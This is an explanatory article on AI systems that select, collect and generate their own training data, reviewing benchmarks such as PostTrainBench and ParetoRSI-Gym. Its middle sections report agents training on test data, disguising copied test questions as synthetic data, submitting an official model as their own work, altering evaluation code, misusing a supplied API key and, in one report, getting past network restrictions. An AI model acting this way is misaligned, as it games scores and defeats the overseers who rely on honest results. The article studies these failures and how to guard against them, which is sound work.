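# Goal-directed data seeking: AI systems that choose, collect and generate their own training data

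## What it means for an AI system to seek its own training data

Data seeking means deciding which new training data to obtain, and obtaining it, as part of the learning process. In most machine learning, people gather a dataset, train a model on it, look at where the model fails and gather more data. In a data-seeking system, software makes some or all of those decisions. The seeking is goal-directed when it serves a final objective that people set. The system then pursues sub-goals, which are narrower skills or bodies of knowledge that should serve the final objective, and it may replace them as it improves. A source is anything that yields training data, such as a website, a search query, a database, a simulator, an experiment, a person or another model.

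### How a model learns, and what its data leaves out

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, people supply N examples, each of which pairs an input x with a correct output y. Training adjusts the parameters until the average error is small:

average error = (1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's output for example i, and the loss function L measures how far that output is from the correct answer yᵢ. A language model learns from text in much the same way, with a passage as the input and the next word as the correct output. The sum includes only the N examples. If none of them involves booking a train, training doesn't directly correct the model's mistakes about booking trains. Large models can apply much of what they learn from one kind of example to another, but less reliably the further a task is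 from their training data.

In reinforcement learning, a model, usually called an agent, takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The agent produces its own experience, but Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that it still has the limits of a model trained on a fixed dataset, because agents mostly train in simulators and a simulator acts as a dataset. An agent can try every button on a simulated shopping site and still learn nothing about a page design that the programmers left out. Any fixed dataset is also incomplete, since no finite collection holds every fact, and it does not change as the world does.

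### An outer loop that obtains data

The proposed method uses two nested loops. The inner loop trains the model on a fixed dataset. The outer loop identifies what the trained model does badly, obtains new data that should help, and adds it to the dataset before the inner loop runs again.

Jiang and colleagues call the outer loop's work active collection. They distinguish it from two older techniques with similar aims, which select from data that somebody has already supplied, whereas active collection must first obtain the data. In active learning, a model starts with a pool of unlabeled examples and picks the ones a person should label. In curriculum learning, the examples or simulator settings already exist, and the method decides which to train on and when.

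In probability theory, the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes that could occur. Active learning and curriculum learning change how often a model trains on each item within the support of its training data, whereas active collection enlarges the support. Readers can therefore check a claim about self-directed learning by asking whether the system could have obtained something that nobody had put in the pool. A program that ranks documents in a fixed archive fails this check, however good its ranking is.

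The 2022 work is a position paper that remains useful mainly for its vocabulary. It presents an argument and a framework but no experiment, and Jiang and colleagues concede that they have no specific method for the search they describe.

### The web assistant

The same paper illustrates the loops with a virtual assistant that chats with a user and operates websites for them. It might search for the answer to a question, buy a product or hail a cab. Its final objective is to do its users' tasks well. New shops open, sites change their layouts and users think of new requests, so no dataset gathered before release can cover everything the assistant will encounter.

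People first train the assistant on conversations between humans, human judgements of its replies, and recordings of simple programs that carry out common tasks on many websites. It also practises in a simulator. After release, the outer loop starts and uses data from two sources. The first is the assistant's own work, from which it keeps the interactions that went badly. The second is a separate effort to find patterns in the failures, such as a website where navigation often fails, and to collect data that addresses them. This data could include dialogues from paid contributors, recordings of a person taking over when the assistant becomes very uncertain, or demonstration videos from YouTube. The new data updates the simulator and the training set, the assistant retrains, and the cycle repeats.

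The assistant must select data that targets its weaknesses, because retraining on everything it did would feed its own habits back into its training. Jiang and colleagues call this the bootstrap problem. Their design also leaves much of the work to people, including crowdsourced collection and hand-coded changes to the simulator. Data seeking is a matter of degree, so a system can still qualify when people carry out several steps of the loop.

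### Exploration, proxies and held-out tests

Any such loop has to divide its effort between exploitation (using sources known to be good) and exploration (trying sources of unknown value). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant can run 1,000 practice sessions in a round. On a familiar hotel site, one session in ten yields a useful training example, so pure exploitation yields about 100 examples. If the assistant spends 100 of those sessions on a pharmacy site instead, it gives up about ten examples. The pharmacy site may yield nothing, but if three sessions in ten are useful there, the round yields about 120 examples, and the next round can send far more sessions there. Because exploration gives up known gains now for uncertain gains later, a system that counts only the current round will explore too little.

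The invented example also assumes that the system can recognise a useful example. Usually it cannot do so directly, so it relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The assistant in the 2022 paper judges an interaction by whether the user engaged with what it offered, although many users will click on a wrong answer. Choosing sources also requires proxies, because nobody can observe in advance how much the system will learn from a source. One candidate is learning progress, how fast the model's error on some kind of data is falling.

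A system that optimises a proxy can raise its score on the proxy without improving at the real task. The standard defence is a held-out test, a set of examples kept out of training to measure learning rather than memorisation. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this defence in a test of AI agents that gather training data for other models. After each round, the agents saw scores and individual answers from one set of benchmarks. Wang and colleagues judged the results on a second set that the agents never saw. The two sets were different benchmarks for programming, but for the other four subjects they contained different questions from the same benchmarks, which is a weaker test of whether a skill carries over.

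### Three ways to obtain data

The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) sorts ways of acquiring data into curating existing data, interacting with an environment and generating new data.

Static curation draws on text, code and other records that people have already published. Engineers long chose this data with hand-written rules, such as blocklists and length limits, but models now make more of the choices. Craw4LLM, a web crawler, estimates how much each page would contribute to a language model's training and visits the most promising pages first. Yang and colleagues report that it achieved over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection after crawling 21% of the web addresses. Static curation includes both collection and selection, which Jiang and colleagues distinguish. Craw4LLM collects data because it decides which pages to fetch,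 whereas classifiers that filter pages a crawler has already fetched only select data.

In environment interaction, the system acts and records what happens. Two projects in the survey resemble the web assistant. Go-Browse treats a website as a map of linked pages and reuses what it learned on earlier visits. It gathered about 10,000 successful attempts at tasks, some 40,000 steps in all. In InSTA, a language model invents tasks for a website, agents attempt them on the live site, and an automatic evaluator selects the successful attempts to keep, without any human labelling. The weak point is the evaluator, because any failed attempt it wrongly approves becomes training data.

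In synthetic generation, the model produces its own training examples. Self-Instruct, an early method, started with 175 tasks and prompted a model to write more, which yielded over 52,000 instructions after filtering. Later systems use a proposer, which invents tasks, and a solver, which learns by attempting them. The two are often copies of one model.

The choice among these depends on the gap the loop has to fill. Curation takes few resources per word and works at enormous scale, but it can supply only what somebody has published. Interaction takes the most resources per example, and Yang and colleagues consider its data largely irreplaceable, because a record of how a real site responded to a click has to come from that site. Generation can target any topic or level of difficulty, though its examples may grow alike. The assistant might use curated help pages to learn how refunds work,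 live sessions to learn one shop's refund form, and generated conversations to practise responding to the many ways customers ask.

Few systems combine all this in one loop. ALAS, which the survey singles out, comes close. It writes a curriculum for a subject, retrieves current information from the web, turns that information into questions and answers, and trains on them. It then revises the curriculum based on test results, so its sub-goals change from round to round.

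### From artificial curiosity to the systems of 2026

The idea is older than language models. Jiang and colleagues credit the computer scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Jeff Clune with earlier proposals for agents that seek novelty and set their own challenges. Schmidhuber called this "artificial curiosity". His PowerPlay algorithm searched simultaneously for new tasks and for programs to solve them, but it relied on random search, which Jiang and colleagues judge computationally infeasible.

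In 2023 Jiang restated the 2022 argument for a wider audience in *Software²*, published in The Gradient. The title extends "Software 2.0", the researcher Andrej Karpathy's term for deep learning. In ordinary software, a programmer writes instructions. In Software 2.0, the programmer supplies an objective and examples, and training finds the program. In Software², people would specify an exploration objective, and the system would search for its own tasks and data. Jiang left open how closely people should guide that search. If they keep it close to tasks they already value, it may miss odd-looking tasks that would have served as stepping stones. If they do not, it may spend effort on material that is of no use to anyone.

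The essay also cited a forecast that training sets might outgrow the supply of good web text as early as 2025. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats the shortage as a fact. It says that developers have used almost the entire internet for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, and it presents agents' interactions with the world as a new source of data.

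Headlines about "recursive self-improvement" are a poor guide to how much developers let models direct the supply of training data, because companies use the phrase differently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some apply it to any feedback from AI on a model's improvement, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. The article also cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude models lead 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision. That figure covers research of every kind, with no separate share for choosing data.

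*ParetoRSI-Gym*, published in October 2026, isolates the question better. Its agents searched Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets, downloaded promising datasets, selected entries from them and trained a small language model on the selection. They did this for five rounds, using at most 40,000 entries per round, and revised a written set of principles as the scores came in. People fixed the starting models, the five subjects and the training method, leaving the agents only a few settings to choose. The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 5, raised scores on the held-out tests by 2.3 points, averaged over the subjects and three starting models. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised them by 0.6, and a third system lowered them by 0.3. In seven of the nine pairings of agent and starting model, the proxy score peaked before the last round. Results were particularly poor in mathematics,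 where every model trained by Claude Code or Codex scored below its starting point after the final round. Current agents can therefore find useful data unaided, but they do not reliably keep improving a model with it.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tests whether Claude can improve other models' alignment, meaning how well they behave as intended. Claude proposed training methods and data to correct faults such as deception and flattery. In one trial, which Anthropic described in August 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used just over 2,000 training examples, built from simple templates or public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. People chose the faults and the benchmarks, and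 forbade Claude to copy its own alignment directly into the other model. A monitoring agent read every method before it ran, but a review of about 1,600 transcripts from the wider study still found attempts at cheating in 39.

Routine errors also hold agents back, because automated data work involves many small technical steps. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that even powerful agents spoiled training data by making mistakes when packing text to the right length or by using the wrong conversation format. It addressed this by giving the agent tools based on human experts' practice.

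Companies claim more than this evidence shows. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, the Chinese developer MiniMax says that its model M2.7 took part in its own development and handled 30 to 50% of a research team's workflow. But the company lists "data construction" without human involvement as a future aim. Xu Weixian, a developer of ASI-Evolve, a research system that adjusts training data along with model designs, says in New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* that humans always propose the initial purpose and core ideas. The start-up Induction Labs claims to have trained a model of a computer terminal solely on experience that another model chose to explore, but the account in IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* is promotional and relies on the company's own figures.

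Google is exploring whether models can keep learning "out in the wild" after training, its AI chief Demis Hassabis said in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (January 2026). His company's AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, where a program can easily check whether a move is legal. As Hassabis noted, the real world is much messier, and a web assistant has no set rules for checking whether it bought the right shoes.

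Whoever builds such a loop has to set the final objective and the rules on sources, divide the objective into sub-goals, estimate what the model would learn from each source, choose where to search, generate data that the search cannot find, and check both the data and the resulting system. The loop can get stuck in a local optimum, a state that no small change improves although a better state exists elsewhere. It can also drift, meaning that the data, the model or its goals change gradually over many rounds in ways nobody intended.

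## Setting the final objective and the rules on sources

People can state the final objective as a fixed target dataset, a benchmark score or an open-ended aim. This choice determines what the system can measure and what it will neglect. People also need to decide separately which sources the system may use, because the data that would raise its score most is often data they don't want it to use.

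### Three forms of final objective

With a target dataset, people supply examples of what the model should handle, and the system seeks further data that lowers the model's error on them. The error is quick to compute, but it measures only how well the model handles those examples.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, write this kind of objective as a formula:

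choose r from U to maximise (1/K) × Σ sₖ(M(r))

Here r is a recipe, a full set of choices about data sources, data processing, the mixture of subjects and the training settings. M(r) is the model the recipe produces, K is the number of subjects, and sₖ is the model's mean score on the benchmarks for subject k. U is the set of recipes that the task's constraints permit. The score allows any two recipes to be compared, even if one uses downloaded textbooks and the other uses simulated conversations.

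The average also depends on a decision about how much each kind of task matters. Suppose the web assistant's builders test it on shopping, travel and pharmacy orders, and 90% of its users' requests concern shopping. With equal weights, a ten-point gain on pharmacy orders raises the average as much as a ten-point gain on shopping, and the system will divide its search for data accordingly. A score that counts completed purchases also won't reflect an unwanted warranty in the basket unless someone has added a test for it.

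An open-ended aim, such as doing better on ever more tasks, is harder to state. Jiang and colleagues make it precise by comparing two models on a set of tasks. Model A is more general than model B if A meets a minimum standard on more of the tasks and also does at least as well as B on the other tasks where B meets the standard. Suppose last month's assistant meets the standard on 60 of 100 tasks and this month's on 75, but this month's is worse at refunds, which the old one handled well. By this definition the new assistant is not more general than the old one, even though its average score could be higher.

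The set of tasks is hard to define. Jiang and colleagues include everything that people do, would do or would benefit from, which nobody can list, let alone test a model on. In practice a builder has to test on a sample of tasks and add to it as users bring new requests, so an open-ended aim becomes a series of benchmarks. This is probably the best compromise for the web assistant. Each version of the benchmark gives the outer loop a score to optimize, and updating the benchmark regularly limits how long the system can exploit the quirks of any one version.

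### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) tested what agents do when their objective is a benchmark score and they are free to choose their data. It concerns post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions.

Each run paired one of four base models with one of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations. The base models were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, all small by current standards. The agent had ten hours on one H100 graphics processor, with unrestricted internet access but no starter code, training data or suggested settings. It could score its model on the target benchmark at any time with a script that Rank and colleagues supplied. The rules forbade it from training on the test data, altering the script or fine-tuning any model except the one it was given.

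In one run, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. It searched the web for a dataset of programming exercises and wrote a filter to drop any example that defined a function with a name from the test. Its first attempt used 203,178 examples and ran out of time 38% of the way through. The agent cut the set to 20,000, repaired a missing configuration file and finished with a run on 30,000. The score rose from 0% to 37.3% in nine hours and twenty minutes. Agents seldom experimented with training methods. They all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and spent their effort on data and settings.

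Rank and colleagues averaged each agent's scores over the four base models, then took a weighted average over the benchmarks. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to 1 / (official score − base score), where the official score is that of the developer's own post-trained version of the model. Benchmarks on which developers gained little therefore count for more. One point in competition mathematics counts as much as about three points in function calling, the skill of turning a request into a correctly formatted command for another program.

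The table compares the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, with the official models and the base models. The few-shot column shows results for the base models with some worked examples in the prompt but no training.

| Benchmark | Subject | Weight | Base (%) | Base, few-shot (%) | Best agent (%) | Official (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
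| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.22 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy | Health advice | 0.18 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.11 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 0.09 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | Creative writing | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | Function calling | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
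| Weighted average | | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The best agent's score of 23.2% is about three times that of the untrained base models and less than half that of the official ones. But putting a few examples in the prompt raises the base models' score to 18.1%, because much of their initial failure comes from answering in the wrong format. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test, they started at 8.5%, below the 25% that random guessing would earn. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach about 30% fairly easily, just by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers.

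The best agent worked autonomously for ten hours, and its entire lead over few-shot prompting comes from function calling, a benchmark that requires an exact output format. Without that benchmark, and with the same weights on the others, the agent averages 18.9% and the few-shot base models average 19.4%.

Agents beat the official models in three narrow cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. On the same benchmark, an agent raised SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. On GPQA, an agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 33%, compared with 31%. Official post-training can take thousands of GPU hours, but it has to improve many skills at once, whereas each agent trained its model for a single test. The 89% also calls for caution because GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on function-calling test data in runs with three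 of the four base models. Rank and colleagues assigned the base model's score to every run they caught cheating, so the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed inspection.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. In the abstract of the later conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scores 27.9%, still below the official models' 51.1%. Newer models may well do better.

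### How the agents chose their data

Most agents wrote in their notes that they had to avoid contamination (letting test material into the training data), and they mostly used separate public datasets. But when Rank and colleagues extended the study to more agents, an audit raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, including eight on HumanEval. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive case and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

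The crudest method was to download the benchmark and train on it. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times. Other agents copied test questions into their scripts and labelled them synthetic, and Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions but left the logic and test cases identical. Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval, which an agent could do without realizing the problems came from there. In subtler cases, agents used the evaluation to decide what data to create. Opus 4.6 studied which function-calling questions its model had failed and generated examples to address those failures, while Kimi K2.5 read the health benchmark's marking criteria and wrote data to match.

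Some of this looks like error, because the function-calling benchmark is on Hugging Face in a subset labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to identify it as test data.

Agents also broke the rules on models and services. After repeated failures in training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official Qwen3-1.7B as its own work. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, Claude had also downloaded a finished model, and a Codex agent had altered the evaluation software to raise its score. The paper's abstract mentions agents using API keys (codes that give a program access to an online service) that they found, but the main text describes something narrower. Rank and colleagues supplied an OpenAI key that some evaluations needed, told agents to use it for nothing else, and found one violation. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged the ban about two and a half hours into a run, then used the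 key around the seventh hour to generate writing examples, after several training attempts had produced garbled text. Rank and colleagues suspect that the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once.

The judge that flagged these cases was also an agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex, and it read the code that each run left behind. Its instructions described the code's author as a student who could look at test questions and use similar datasets, but could not train on any part of the test, even on its questions with different answers. Data with an unclear overlap was also forbidden. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have missed violations or flagged innocent runs, so the 23 flags do not establish how often the agents cheated.

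### AutoTrainess and the use of test failures

*AutoTrainess*, from June 2026, used the same benchmark to test whether written procedures for planning, data, training, evaluation and record-keeping help an agent. The procedures raised GPT-5.4's average score from 23.2% to 26.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1% to 19.6%. These comparisons are more reliable than any with Rank and colleagues' results, because the hardware differed and GPT-5.4 scored only 20.2% in their study. In a further trial with Qwen3-4B, removing the data procedure lowered the score by 3.5 points and removing the training procedure lowered it by 12.4, so better data handling accounted for only part of the improvement.

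*AutoTrainess* forbids the agent to train on benchmark examples, on any part of them, or on data whose overlap with the benchmark it cannot rule out. The agent must keep its sources traceable and may not use remote APIs to build data. Yet after each round it receives a summary of 15 randomly chosen test examples, with the correct answers and its model's replies. It then classifies the model's failures and builds new data to correct them.

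Rank and colleagues list data built from specific test failures as contamination, although their judge's instructions allow agents to view the test questions. What counts as contamination is therefore unclear even among people who use the same benchmark. This affects how to interpret the gains, because choosing data that closely resembled the benchmark was one of the changes most often associated with improvement in *AutoTrainess*.

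An outer loop has to learn from failures, so banning it from studying them would defeat its purpose. The builder can instead set aside a development set for feedback and hide the final test from the system, much as *ParetoRSI-Gym* does. This leaves fewer tasks for the final test, and new ones are expensive to write. The system also gets no feedback on weaknesses that only the final test would expose.

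### Why the objective cannot supply the rule

The system values a source by how much training on it raises the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the web assistant completes 80 of 200 benchmark tasks. Training on shops' help pages would raise this to 90, and live practice would raise it to 110. Training on recordings of the correct clicks for all 200 test tasks could raise it to 200. The system would then value the three sources at 10, 30 and up to 120 tasks. No legitimate source could be valued above the recordings, because they can remove all the model's errors on the tasks being scored. A better method of estimating the value of sources would only lead the system to the recordings sooner. The score would be the same whether the assistant had learned to use shops or had memorised 200 sequences of clicks.

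Experiments on leaked tests show that a model's score can rise without a matching rise in its broader skill. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* compares models that were pretrained on test questions with models that were not, after post-training both on clean data. Supervised fine-tuning inflated the contaminated models' scores only on the leaked benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also improved their scores on similar benchmarks that had not leaked, so a builder who checks for contamination by comparing scores on related tests might miss it.

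In Liu and colleagues' formula, a rule on sources belongs in U, the set of permitted recipes. If a builder instead subtracted a penalty from the score for each violation, a large enough gain would outweigh the penalty, and the penalty would apply only when somebody noticed the violation. Restricting U prevents the system from breaking the rule for a higher score, provided the restriction holds in practice.

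### Four rules and what they cost

A provenance rule requires a record of where each example came from and how the system changed it. With this record, people can trace a programming exercise back to a dataset derived from HumanEval, or remove everything that came from a source they later find to be poisoned. Keeping the record takes work at every step, and the rule excludes data of unknown origin, which is common on the web. The version in *AutoTrainess*, which excludes data unless the agent can rule out an overlap with the test, is even more demanding, because hardly anyone can prove that a large web dataset contains no paraphrase of a test question.

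Permission covers what the system may use, including websites, accounts, paid services, other models and people's records. The web assistant's builders might let it browse shops but forbid it to place real orders or keep customers' addresses. It would then get little practice at checkout, where mistakes do most harm, unless somebody built a simulated shop. The ban on remote APIs in *AutoTrainess* similarly limits the agent to models it can run locally, which are usually weaker teachers. Rank and colleagues think agents will probably need methods such as learning from more capable models to match the official models, so a broad ban may exclude one of the best legitimate sources.

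Licences set the legal terms on which others may copy and reuse material. A page can be public while its terms forbid training on it. Software can read a licence label, but labels are sometimes missing, and whoever compiled a dataset may not have had the right to license everything in it. A builder can accept only clearly licensed material and send doubtful cases to a person, but this slows the loop and leaves less data. More of the remaining data then comes from publishers who license openly, such as encyclopaedias and open-source projects, few of which resemble a shop.

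Exact text matching isn't enough to keep test questions out of training data, because it misses paraphrases and translations. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two of Nvidia's language models, describes a four-stage check of post-training data against 30 benchmarks. The check first shortlists pairs of training samples and test questions that may overlap. A strong model then decides whether each pair is a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or method, or a harmless similarity in style. The check removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, which matched 1,808 questions in 22 of the benchmarks. The main burden is the screening, which at that percentage covered about 23 million samples and which a data-seeking system has to repeat whenever it collects more data. The check also works only for tests whose questions the builder has.

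Training and test data can share an origin without sharing any text. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built a prediction task in which many samples came from the same source, such as one user or device. The value to predict was the sum of three parts:

value = pattern in the features + offset of the source + noise

Each source had its own fixed offset. When the same sources appeared in the training and test data, a model could look up the offset and score well, but this did not help on new sources. The web assistant faces the same risk if its builders split recorded tasks at random into training and test sets, because it may memorise the layout of a shop that appears in both sets. To measure how it copes with unfamiliar shops, they should reserve whole sites for the test, even though the assistant then cannot train on them.

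### Making the rules hold

NIST, the US standards agency, advises people who run AI evaluations to close loopholes in task design and to state clear rules in the prompt. The evidence suggests that builders should not rely on the prompt.

Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents three kinds of task, each with an optional shortcut that raised the public score but failed on a hidden test. Language-model judges classed 57.1% of runs as cheating. Half of the runs included an explicit warning against leakage and similar shortcuts, and the cheating rate was 54.0% in those runs and 60.2% in the others. GPT-5.4 cheated 24 percentage points less often with the warning, but DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 8 points more often. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. Misunderstanding cannot explain most cases, because six of the seven agents had usually named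 the shortcut or questioned their own method. The results show that an agent can recognise a forbidden shortcut and still take it, but the rates may not carry over to a data-seeking loop, because the tasks used artificial tables of numbers and the agents did not look for data.

A stronger arrangement prevents the agent from taking the forbidden step. In the system built by Liu and colleagues, the agent finds datasets, writes prompts for generating data and proposes mixtures, while a fixed program handles loading, training and scoring and keeps evaluation data out of training. Even with this restriction, the system averaged 41.1% over six benchmarks with Qwen3-1.7B, against 15.4% for the strongest rival method, and 53.8% against 40.8% with Qwen3-4B. Liu and colleagues weight three subjects equally, so these figures are not comparable with PostTrainBench's averages. One drawback is that the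 agent can use only the kinds of data and training that the program supports. A milder problem also remains, because the system submits whichever version scored highest on the target benchmarks during the search, and that version may just have been lucky on those questions.

Restricting an agent's access also protects the test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early trials in which agents could read files left over from previous evaluations, which gave them the answer key. Builders can keep answers, passwords and paid services on machines that the agent cannot reach, but they also have to test the barrier. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that in September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run consulted an outside chatbot despite network restrictions.

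Inspecting each run afterwards can catch some of what gets through, as it did in PostTrainBench, but builders need to measure the inspector's accuracy on cases they didn't use to tune it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. That judge had a different task, but one that looks for contamination could have the same weakness. Before relying on such a judge, a builder should have people label a fresh sample of the loop's own runs and compare their labels with the judge's.

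## Breaking the objective into sub-goals and revising them

An objective such as doing users' tasks well is too broad to guide a search for data. No single dataset teaches it, and a failed task doesn't show which ability was missing. The system therefore divides the objective into sub-goals and keeps dividing until each one is narrow enough to suggest what data would teach it. For the web assistant, it might start with shopping, travel and pharmacy orders. It might then divide shopping into finding the right product, checking out and returning goods, and divide checking out into entering an address and choosing a delivery slot.

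The result is a tree with the final objective at the root, in which each node's value is what it adds to its parent. To use invented numbers, suppose new data improves address entry enough to raise the checkout score by ten points. If each checkout point adds half a point to the shopping score, and shopping counts for 90% of the final score, the data adds 10 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 4.5 points to the final score. The same improvement in a pharmacy's checkout would add 0.25 points if pharmacy orders counted for 5%. Some skills have several parents, such as using a pop-up calendar, which helps with both delivery slots and hotel bookings. The value of such a skill is the sum of what it adds to each parent.

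### Why priorities change

The value of a sub-goal also depends on how good the system already is at the others. Take a purchase that needs two skills, finding the right product (A) and checking out (B). In this invented example, the assistant succeeds at A 90% of the time and at B 30% of the time. If the two succeed or fail independently of each other, then

chance of success = A × B = 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

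Raising A by 0.05 gives 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, a gain of 0.015. Raising B by 0.05 gives 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315, a gain of 0.045. The same improvement is worth three times as much in checkout as in product search. As checkout improves, the difference disappears:

| A | B | Chance of success | Gain from raising A by 0.05 | Gain from raising B by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
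| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Checkout data keeps its value, but search data becomes more valuable because the assistant can now buy more of the products it finds. A system that set its priorities only at the start would miss this change. A system also has to consider effort. If five points of checkout took four times as much work as five points of search, search would be the better choice at the start, because checkout's gain for the same amount of work would be about 0.011 (0.045 / 4), which is less than the gain from search.

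The assumption of independence is often wrong, because a badly designed shop can make both search and checkout fail. If search succeeds on 90% of tasks and checkout on 30%, both could succeed on anywhere from 20% to 30% of tasks. At 30%, every successful checkout happens on a task where search also succeeds, so improving search alone would not help. The builder can avoid the assumption by measuring checkout only on tasks where the assistant found the right product. Multiplying that checkout rate by the search rate gives the chance that both succeed.

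Multiplying also assumes that the task requires both skills. Suppose the assistant can find a product through either the search box, which works 90% of the time, or the menus, which work 30% of the time. If the two methods fail independently, it succeeds 1 − (0.1 × 0.7) = 93% of the time. Improving search by five points would raise overall success by 3.5 points, while the same improvement to the menus would raise it by only 0.5, so training the stronger skill helps more. A system therefore has to account for how its sub-goals combine as well as its score on each.

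### Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to propose sub-goals for an agent in Minecraft, an open-ended video game in which players gather materials and make tools. The overall goal was to discover as many diverse things as possible. The prompt included this goal, the agent's surroundings and possessions, and the tasks the agent had completed or failed. GPT-4 proposed a next task that was not too hard, wrote a program to carry it out, and revised the program after errors. After four failed attempts, the agent moved on to another task. Successful programs went into a library for reuse in harder tasks. Voyager doesn't train the model, so it is only a forerunner of data-seeking systems.

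The agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. When Wang and colleagues chose tasks at random instead of letting GPT-4 choose them, the number fell by 93%, because many tasks are too hard until the agent has done others. A curriculum written by hand also did worse, because it wasn't adapted to the agent's situation. Removing the step in which GPT-4 checked whether a task had succeeded cut the number of items by 73%, so the agent depended heavily on knowing when a sub-goal was complete. GPT-4 also proposed some impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game. The web assistant could likewise set out to learn a refund form that a shop doesn't have, and a limit on attempts keeps the effort wasted on such tasks small.

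The wording of the overall goal affects which sub-goals a model proposes. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later project that added vision, Voyager's instructions focused on collecting resources, which kept it from more complex tasks such as building. Wording was probably not the only cause, because the version of GPT-4 available to Wang and colleagues could not process images, and Voyager built a house when people either criticised its work or divided the job into steps.

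### ALAS

ALAS applies a similar method to training data. Atreja (2025), in *ALAS*, designed it to teach a language model about developments that came after its original training. A person describes a subject and sets limits on topics and spending. Each round then has seven steps:

1. A model writes a curriculum. Each topic has a summary, prerequisites, learning objectives and a level of difficulty, and fundamentals come first.
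2. An agent researches each topic on the web, favouring official documentation, and writes questions and answers with citations.
3. The system fine-tunes the model on these pairs, usually for one to three passes.
4. Another language model grades the trained model's answers to test questions.
5. For each wrong answer, the system trains the model to prefer the reference answer to its own, a method called direct preference optimization.
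6. The grader tests the model again.
7. The planner revises the curriculum. Weak topics get more work, and topics that the model has mastered can lead to harder ones.

Let Aₜ be the accuracy on the test questions after round t. The loop continues while

Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁ > δ, or any topic's accuracy is below τ

with typical values of δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.90. The first condition keeps the loop running while it still brings gains. The second prevents a good average from hiding a weak topic, but it also means that one topic stuck at 60% would keep the loop running forever. Elsewhere in the paper, Atreja gives a simpler rule, which is to stop when accuracy levels off or the budget runs out. That rule ends the loop but may abandon the stuck topic. A builder could combine the two by adding a limit on attempts for each topic, as in Voyager.

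In a trial on new Python features, the first round covered ten topics with ten question-answer pairs each. The second focused on changes to how Python handles multiple threads. Accuracy rose from about 15% to 90%. On security flaws catalogued in 2024 and 2025, accuracy rose from between 0 and 10% to about 85% after one round. Generating 100 pairs took minutes, and each fine-tuning run on a GPT-4-class model cost tens of dollars.

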